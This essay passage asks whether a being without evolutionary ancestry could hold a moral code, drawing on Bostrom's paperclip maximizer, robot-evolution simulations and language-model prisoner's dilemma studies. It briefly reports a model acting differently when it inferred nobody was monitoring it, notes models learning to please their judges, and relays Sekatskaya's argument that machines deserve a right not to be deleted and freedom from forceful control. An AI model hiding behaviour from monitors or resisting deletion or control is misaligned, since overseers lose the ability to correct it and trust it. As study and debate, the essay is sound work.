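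The site accepts that two machines could trust each other if each could read the other's program and predict its decisions, as in the one-shot games between programs. People can't do this. Their position is like that of someone buying a used car that is worth $10,000 if it works and nothing if it doesn't. At $8,000, she should buy it only if she thinks it has more than an 80 per cent chance of working. If she can't tell good cars from bad ones, a salesman who knows this can sell her a bad one, and his assurances don't help her.

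This is a strong reason not to rely on such a promise, but it doesn't show that a being without human feelings can't keep one. Bostrom suggests that a machine might make honouring its commitments one of its final goals so that others would deal with it. It would then have a reason to keep its word even after the deal stopped being useful. This works only if its partners can check that it has made the change. The swimmer can't check whether the being will return her coat, so it would gain nothing from her by changing. But if it already valued keeping its word, it would return the coat anyway.

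### Does intelligence bring moral insight?

In their stories, Yudkowsky and Bostrom assume that a mind can be brilliant and have terrible or pointless goals. Dung begins with weak evidence against this assumption. Few great scientists of the twentieth century supported the Nazis, and many left Germany and Austria and spoke out against Hitler, perhaps because their intelligence helped them to see what was wrong. But many of those who left were Jewish or had other reasons to fear the regime. A. Nobody's essay gives counterexamples, including Josef Mengele, who had scientific training and performed cruel experiments on prisoners at Auschwitz. His case shows that intelligence doesn't guarantee goodness in a human being, but neither example is much evidence about a mind without human feelings.

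Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon give a better argument. People can ask whether their goals are worth pursuing, so a superintelligence should be able to do the same and realize that making paperclips is not worth destroying a planet. Peter Railton suggests that learning to respond to the moral features of a situation may be closely linked to learning to respond to its other features. If so, engineers might find it hard to remove a machine's moral sensitivity without damaging its general intelligence.

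Dung replies that these arguments concern what a machine can work out, while the orthogonality thesis concerns what it wants. A superintelligence might write the best ethics papers in the world and still want only paperclips. It could reconsider its goal but would usually have no motive to change it. Similarly, if you want your football team to win, you have a reason not to start supporting the other side.

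One objection is that people do change their deepest goals. Dung answers that our real final goals may be basic drives, such as those for food and oxygen, which we don't revise. This seems doubtful, since people sometimes starve themselves for a cause. Dung also argues, more plausibly, that humans and machines may differ, because engineers can set a machine's goals separately from its ability to reason. Systems trained by trial and error to collect points in video games have found ways to score by going round in circles. Becoming very skilled at this pointless task didn't lead them to a better goal.

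Olle Häggström considered whether a superintelligence would want to act morally. This seems to follow if there are moral truths, a superintelligence would know them, and sincere moral judgements always motivate whoever makes them. In a 2020 survey that Dung cites, about 65 per cent of specialists in metaethics leaned towards moral realism and about 41 per cent towards this view of motivation, though Dung thinks realists are less likely than others to hold it.

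Dung argues that even the strongest form of this view would not protect anyone, because it is a claim about what counts as a sincere moral judgement. If a machine announced that killing was wrong and then turned everyone into paperclips, the view would imply only that it hadn't sincerely judged killing to be wrong. This seems right, and it means a machine could know every fact about what killing does to people, and use the word "wrong" as we do, without holding a moral code.

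Dung leaves open a question that matters more than how to define a moral judgement. Engineers can train a system to play a game well using almost any reward, but perhaps only some rewards can produce general intelligence, the ability to handle a wide range of real problems. If so, general intelligence would limit a machine's goals. Railton's suggestion would then matter, because the training that made a mind good at understanding people might also make it care about them. Dung's argument is stronger against the claim that a superintelligence must be moral than against the claim that it often would be.

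### What can a story prove?

Someone who claims that every intelligent mind must be moral has to show that Bostrom's paperclip-maker is impossible. If nobody can, the story counts against the claim. But a story can contain a hidden contradiction, just as a drawing can show a staircase that climbs forever. One of Yudkowsky's readers found it hard to believe in creatures that have computers but haven't noticed prime numbers. Another replied that a thought experiment doesn't have to be plausible. That is true when the implausible detail doesn't affect the argument. But if Kant was right that full rationality includes respect for others, a perfectly rational paperclip-maker is impossible, however vividly someone describes it.

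Stories are much worse evidence about what is likely. Bostrom's machine keeps its goal forever, Golem abandons the goals it was given, and Taylor's system discovers duties that horrify its makers. Campolo's cursed person, who can't feel anything, gets up and helps people. Each author could choose the ending. Writers also bring their own assumptions. Bostrom illustrates this with Yudkowsky's remark about old science-fiction magazine covers, which showed monstrous aliens carrying off attractive women. The artists apparently never asked why an alien would find a woman attractive. A writer who imagines a machine as a ruthless businessman may be making the same mistake of assuming human motives.

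Stories about amoral machines, however many there are, could not show that a moral one is impossible. The orthogonality thesis suggests that one is possible, because if almost any final goal can go with almost any level of intelligence, a mind without ancestors could have the final goal of treating strangers fairly. Bostrom's argument about goals would apply to this mind too, so it would have the same reason to keep its goal of fairness as the paperclip machine has to keep making paperclips.

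## What have artificial agents shown about morality without ancestry?

Researchers have tested simulated robots and language models, which have no biological ancestors, to see when they help one another. None of these experiments removes an evolutionary past, repeated interaction and vulnerability all at once, and some give the agents simulated ancestors.

### Robots with simulated ancestors

In *A Quantitative Test of Hamilton's Rule for the Evolution of Altruism*, Waibel, Floreano and Keller (2011) simulated groups of eight small wheeled robots that pushed food items towards a white wall. A robot that delivered an item could keep the reward or give it up so that the other seven shared a reward. Each robot had 33 genes, which were numbers that controlled how it moved and whether it shared. The genes were random at first. Over 500 generations, robots that earned more were more likely to pass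 on their genes, with some mixing and mutation.

The researchers varied how closely related the robots in a group were (r) by putting copies of the same robot together. They also varied the ratio of what a robot lost by sharing to what the others gained (c/b). They tested 25 combinations, with 20 separate populations for each. Sharing became common whenever r was greater than c/b, as Hamilton's rule predicts, and stayed rare whenever r was smaller. For example, it became common when r was 0.75 and c/b was 0.25, but not when r was 0.25 and c/b was 0.75. When the two were equal, selection favoured neither sharing nor keeping, and the populations drifted in different directions.

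These robots couldn't remember earlier interactions, so their sharing wasn't reciprocity. But they were altruistic only in the biologist's sense of helping others to their own detriment. A robot shared because one number in its controller was high enough, and it had no standard that it could notice itself breaking. The experiment therefore concerns only one part of morality, and the robots acquired that part through selection, as animals do.

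Lasting partners and memory don't guarantee reciprocity. *Evolutionary robotics simulations help explain why reciprocity is rare in nature* (André and Nolfi, 2016) describes simulated robots that foraged in pairs and sometimes got stuck. A stuck robot got free five times faster if its partner stopped foraging and stayed beside it. Robots evolved to help partners that were copies of themselves, but not unrelated ones. The researchers then gave unrelated robots a memory of how often their partner had helped them. After 2,000 generations, the robots in all ten runs still helped very little, and their partner's past helpfulness made no difference to how much they helped.

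Reciprocity was possible and useful for these robots, but it was hard to evolve from selfishness. When the researchers rewarded robots directly for helping only helpful partners, they got efficient reciprocators. When they added about one of these reciprocators per generation to evolving populations, reciprocity survived in all 15 runs. But a selfish robot needed at least 15 separate mutations to become an efficient reciprocator, and the versions in between did badly. Some paid so much attention to their partners that they neglected to eat, and others bumped into their partners and couldn't get away.

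André and Nolfi's result suggests that a being without an evolutionary past could have an advantage. A designer can build a finished reciprocator directly, whereas natural selection has to get through the useless versions in between somehow. André and Nolfi don't conclude that reciprocity can never evolve, since people and some other animals clearly have it.

### Language models in repeated games

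Language models are programs that learn to predict text, and they can play a game that is described to them. *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (Zúñiga Bolívar, 2026) asked four recent models to write strategies for a prisoner's dilemma lasting 1,000 rounds. Each model wrote aggressive, cooperative and neutral strategies in response to three styles of prompt. Groups of 12 players using these strategies then went through simulated selection, in which players with higher scores were more likely to leave copies, until only one kind remained.

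When the three kinds of player started in equal numbers, each had a one-in-three chance of taking over by luck alone. Aggressive players took over in only 2 to 27 per cent of runs, depending on the model and prompt, and cooperative players won most often in ten of the twelve combinations. In a harsher setting, eight of the twelve players started aggressive and one move in ten went wrong at random. Aggressive players then took over in 52 to 77 per cent of runs, compared with the 67 per cent expected by luck alone.

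This fits the older finding that cooperation can do well when players meet many times. It is weaker evidence about the models' own dispositions, because their instructions specified which kind of strategy to write.

*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) had 25 models choose the moves themselves. The prompt for the prisoner's dilemma gave the payoffs, the history of play and the number of rounds (ten), and used neutral labels such as "J" and "F" for the two options. Cooperation rates ranged from 1.5 per cent for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6. People who play a single round cooperate about 37 per cent of the time.

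The last round is the most relevant to a being with no repeated social life, because nobody can respond to what a player does in it. Claude Opus 4.6 almost always cooperated in the first round and cooperated 57 per cent of the time in the tenth, compared with 10 to 20 per cent for people. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time until the ninth round and never in the tenth. Words about trust and reputation often appeared in the written reasoning of Gemini 3 models up to the ninth round, then gave way to words about strategy and defection.

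The Gemini models didn't behave as their talk of trust suggested they would. They may have been hypocritical, but a player that values trust only for what it earns could use the same words sincerely. In a 2024 experiment by Ryan Greenblatt and colleagues, a model also behaved differently when it inferred that nobody was monitoring it. Claude's cooperation in the last round looks more like holding oneself to a standard, though Affonso points out that the model may simply not be inclined to reason backwards from the end of the game.

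This last round is the closest these experiments come to our being's situation. The model has no biological ancestors and will not play its partner again, and losing points in a game probably doesn't harm it. But it has just played nine rounds with that partner, it may treat the points as if they mattered, and it learned about games from human writing.

These models are also not reliable stand-ins for people. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026) compared five small models with human players. The models played either a fixed partner or a changing series of partners, and in the second case the researchers told them about the changes. In both cases, all five cooperated at a different rate from people. *How Personas Can Influence Agents to Play Split or Steal* (2026) describes an earlier study in which another model, Llama-3, cooperated markedly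 more than people do.

Groups of language models can also form conventions that nobody gave them. *Unmasking conversational bias in AI multiagent systems* describes an experiment by Ashery and colleagues in which agents were repeatedly paired at random and each picked a word from a short list. They gained if the words matched and lost if they didn't. After many pairings, the whole group used the same word, sometimes one that an agent alone was unlikely to pick. A shared rule can therefore arise among agents without ancestors. But agreeing on a word is like agreeing which side of the road to drive on, and Foot would ask what good or harm depended on it before calling it moral.

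### Twenty prehistoric societies

In *Why Are We Moral?*, Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2025) had language models play hunter-gatherers. The agents could gather plants, hunt, talk, share, rob, fight and have children. They lost health over time and died if it ran out. Each run began with eight agents, two of each of four moral types, and children inherited their parent's type.

The instructions told selfish agents to live long and have as many children as possible, but not to look after them, and allowed them to lie, steal and fight. Kin-focused agents were to make sacrifices for relatives and could rob or kill anybody else. Reciprocal agents cared about others who shared their moral outlook, and universal agents cared about everyone. The table shows how many runs ended with at least one agent of each type alive.

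| Setting | Runs | Universal | Reciprocal | Kin-focused | Selfish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plenty of food, types visible | 8 | 4 | 2 | 6 | 2 |
| Scarce food | 4 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Less time to talk before acting | 4 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Types hidden | 4 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| All settings | 20 | 12 | 10 | 8 | 4 |

Selfish agents did worst overall. When food was scarce, some of them attacked each other, reasoning that another selfish agent was a dangerous competitor. Universal agents did best when agents couldn't see each other's types. Zhou and colleagues suggest that reciprocal agents sometimes mistook friends for enemies in this setting, while universal agents helped everybody, so they couldn't make this mistake and others had no reason to misread them.

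With only four runs in most settings, a difference between two survivals and three means very little. The agents were also told how to behave, so any single agent's kindness or cruelty shows only that the model could play the part. The researchers accept this and say their findings are about which types survived, which no prompt specified. But the language model behind the agents was probably trained on a lot of text about the benefits of cooperation, which could have affected how it played every part.

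The agents in this simulated world have parents, meet repeatedly and can die. The study is therefore better evidence about why morality might have helped our ancestors than about whether a being without ancestors could have it.

### Is a language model's morality its own or ours?

Outside such experiments, language models discuss right and wrong in familiar terms, condemn cruelty and often refuse to help with it. They start to learn this by predicting enormous amounts of human writing. To predict how a letter of apology continues, it helps to have learned what people apologise for. Developers then have people compare pairs of answers, and adjust the model to give more of the kind those people prefer. Some developers also write a set of principles, have the model criticise and revise its answers using them, and train it on the results.

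Sekatskaya (2026), in *Against Coercion*, treats these as two ways a model can acquire human values, through the writing and through deliberate training. Sekatskaya also notes that the people who compare a model's answers are rarely experts in ethics, and may prefer an answer because it sounds confident or looks well organised. A model could therefore learn to please its judges instead of learning what is right.

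The resulting code is arguably inherited, because people with ancestors, neighbours and fragile bodies wrote the books, judged the answers and chose the principles. If the hive-bees that Darwin imagined had written the books, a model might defend killing one's brothers just as fluently. As with Taylor's fictional system, a model's agreement with us about cruelty isn't independent support for our view.

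On the other side, a being has an evolutionary past only if natural selection shaped its own dispositions through generations of ancestors. Selection did this for the people who wrote the model's training text, but not for the model. If Heyes is right, children also get much of their morality from what adults say, yet people don't conclude that children have no moral code of their own. A child brings inherited feelings to these lessons, and a model may bring none. That difference is a reason to doubt whether the model has a moral code, but it doesn't suggest that the model has an evolutionary past.

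Both arguments seem right, because they are about different questions. A town founded last year can get a legal code by adopting an old city's laws, but this doesn't show how people could develop laws if nobody had ever had any. Likewise, a language model might show that a being without ancestors can have a moral code, if its conduct and reasons are good enough to count as having one, but not that such a code could arise if nobody had ancestors.

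Some people think AI systems have a sort of evolutionary past. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, argues that they already meet the conditions for natural selection, because they vary, newer models take after older ones, and companies drop the unsuccessful ones. He expects this to make them selfish. Boudry (2025), in *The Selfish Machine*, replies that AI development is much more like dog breeding. Breeders decide which dogs have puppies, and they usually choose friendly ones. Developers similarly decide which models to build on, and most customers want helpful, safe models. Boudry agrees that machines could become ruthless if people ever let them compete and reproduce without supervision.

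Affonso's results partly support the comparison with breeding. Cooperation among OpenAI's smaller models fell from 50 per cent to 1.5 per cent over successive versions, while among Google's it rose from 8 per cent to 57 per cent. If human writing alone determined how models behave, models trained on much the same text should cooperate about equally. Which company made a model predicted its cooperation better than its size or reasoning ability did. So even if a model inherits its moral vocabulary from humanity in general, its conduct seems to depend heavily on a few recent decisions by its makers. Breeding doesn't always produce the temperament breeders want, though, since dogs of friendly breeds still sometimes bite.

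To separate a model's morality from ours, researchers would need to train it on writing from which it could learn nothing about right and wrong. Little writing would probably qualify. They would have to exclude novels, court reports, letters, most history, and even some cookbooks, since a recipe may include advice to save some food for guests.

### Railton's learner

An artificial agent might instead learn much of morality from experience. *Ethical Learning, Natural and Artificial* (Railton, 2020) starts from the fact that computer systems have learned a good deal of grammar from examples, without anyone programming in the rules. Railton suggests that they could learn to recognise harm, bad intentions and unfairness in a similar way.

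Railton thinks children learn in much this way. A baby depends on adults and needs to predict what they will do, so it gradually works out what they want, know and intend. Judging whether an act was cruel or merely clumsy requires the same knowledge. By age three or four, children in various cultures object to an adult's rule if they think it is harmful or unfair, which suggests they aren't only repeating what adults told them.

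This kind of learning has to begin with trust. A baby that refused to rely on its eyes until it had proof they worked would never get the proof, because it would have to use its eyes to find it. It would have a similar problem if it refused to rely on anyone until they had proved reliable. Railton concludes that a learner should start by trusting and cooperating, and become more selective as it finds out who deserves its trust.

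Our being could follow this advice, because making a first move doesn't require meeting anyone twice. It could trust each stranger and slowly learn which kinds lie. But it couldn't learn how friends make up after a quarrel, and it would have less reason to become selective about whom it trusts, because misplaced trust would never hurt it.

Railton doesn't think such a learner needs human feelings. Universities and governments have none, yet they make commitments and hold themselves to rules. Artificial agents that could foresee consequences and control their own behaviour might likewise negotiate fair terms with us and keep to them. The comparison is useful but incomplete, because a university is made up of people who can feel ashamed of what it does.

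A more serious gap concerns motivation. Railton's ideal agent understands other people's goals and gives those goals some weight for their own sake. The need to predict people explains the understanding but not the weight, since a swindler needs to predict people too. Railton replies that swindlers can exploit a community that shares knowledge but can't build one. For example, self-driving cars would learn to drive safely much sooner if they pooled their data than if each used its own to gain an advantage over the others. This is a good reason to expect some cooperation from agents that have to learn together, but it has less force for a being that can find out what it needs by itself.

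### Is mutual benefit enough?

Sekatskaya thinks artificial agents might arrive at something like human morality without copying it. Sharks and dolphins evolved separately but have similar shapes because both have to move quickly through water. In the same way, any intelligent species that lives in groups is likely to have a rule against killing its own members, because groups without one tend to die out. The argument applies to artificial agents only if they live in a society where cooperation continues to benefit everyone involved.

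A rule against killing members of one's own group doesn't protect outsiders, and people could become outsiders if machines no longer needed them. A machine that could rewrite itself might then delete its concern for us. Sekatskaya answers by imagining a "Psychopathy Pill" that would stop you caring about babies. You would refuse it, even for a reward and with no risk of punishment, because you care about babies now. A machine might refuse to delete its concern for people for the same reason, if that concern was really part of its character. Sekatskaya adds that people would have to give such machines legal rights, including a right not to be deleted, and stop trying to control them by force.

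If the machines had no such concern, Sekatskaya would rely on their interests. They would need human power grids and supply chains, and each would want protection from the others. These interests would not influence an invulnerable, self-sufficient being, which has no use for a power grid and would gain nothing from a right not to be deleted. The argument about the pill still applies to such a being, but like Bostrom's argument about goals, it gives an agent a reason to preserve whatever it already cares about, whether that is kindness or cruelty.

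Ao and Wu's model, in which strangers meet once and act through AI agents, suggests that mutual benefit may not be enough to sustain cooperation, even among people who can gain and lose. They call an agent "moral" if it is unable to defect, which doesn't require it to have values. The model is therefore about whether people would keep choosing such agents, not whether the agents have a moral code.

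In Ao and Wu's illustrative payoffs, each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if neither does. If only one cooperates, the cooperator gets 0 and the other gets 5. Suppose 40 per cent of people are willing to cooperate with others who do the same, and the rest are selfish. Without moral agents, nobody cooperates and everyone gets 1, because a willing cooperator needs at least an even chance that the other person will cooperate. When moral agents become available, 70 per cent of the willing cooperators choose one. Willing cooperators then average about 1.3, and selfish people average about 2.1.

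Everybody is better off than before, but selfish people gain more, so in the model they become more common. Once willing cooperators make up less than about 23 per cent of people, their average payoff is slightly below the 1 they would get without moral agents. Some still choose a moral agent because they value mutual cooperation beyond its payoff. When willing cooperators have fallen to one sixth of people, nobody chooses a moral agent, and everyone gets 1 again. If people could see what kind of agent they were facing only 80 per cent of the time, moral agents would be less attractive, and the decline would stop at about 21 per cent. If moral agents failed to restrain their users one time in ten, people would go on choosing them for longer, and the decline would continue to between 15 and 16 per cent.

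The universal helpers in the hunter-gatherer simulation did better than these cooperators, perhaps because they lived among the same few companions, who could learn that they were safe to work with. Strangers who meet only once need some other protection. In Ao and Wu's model, the freedom to refuse a deal can protect them, because even selfish people may then choose to deal with a moral agent. But the model also has stable outcomes in which selfish people still do better.

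Refusal works on selfish people because they want the deal. A self-sufficient being would lose nothing if everybody turned it away, so it would have no reason to accept the restriction unless it already thought it should treat people fairly.
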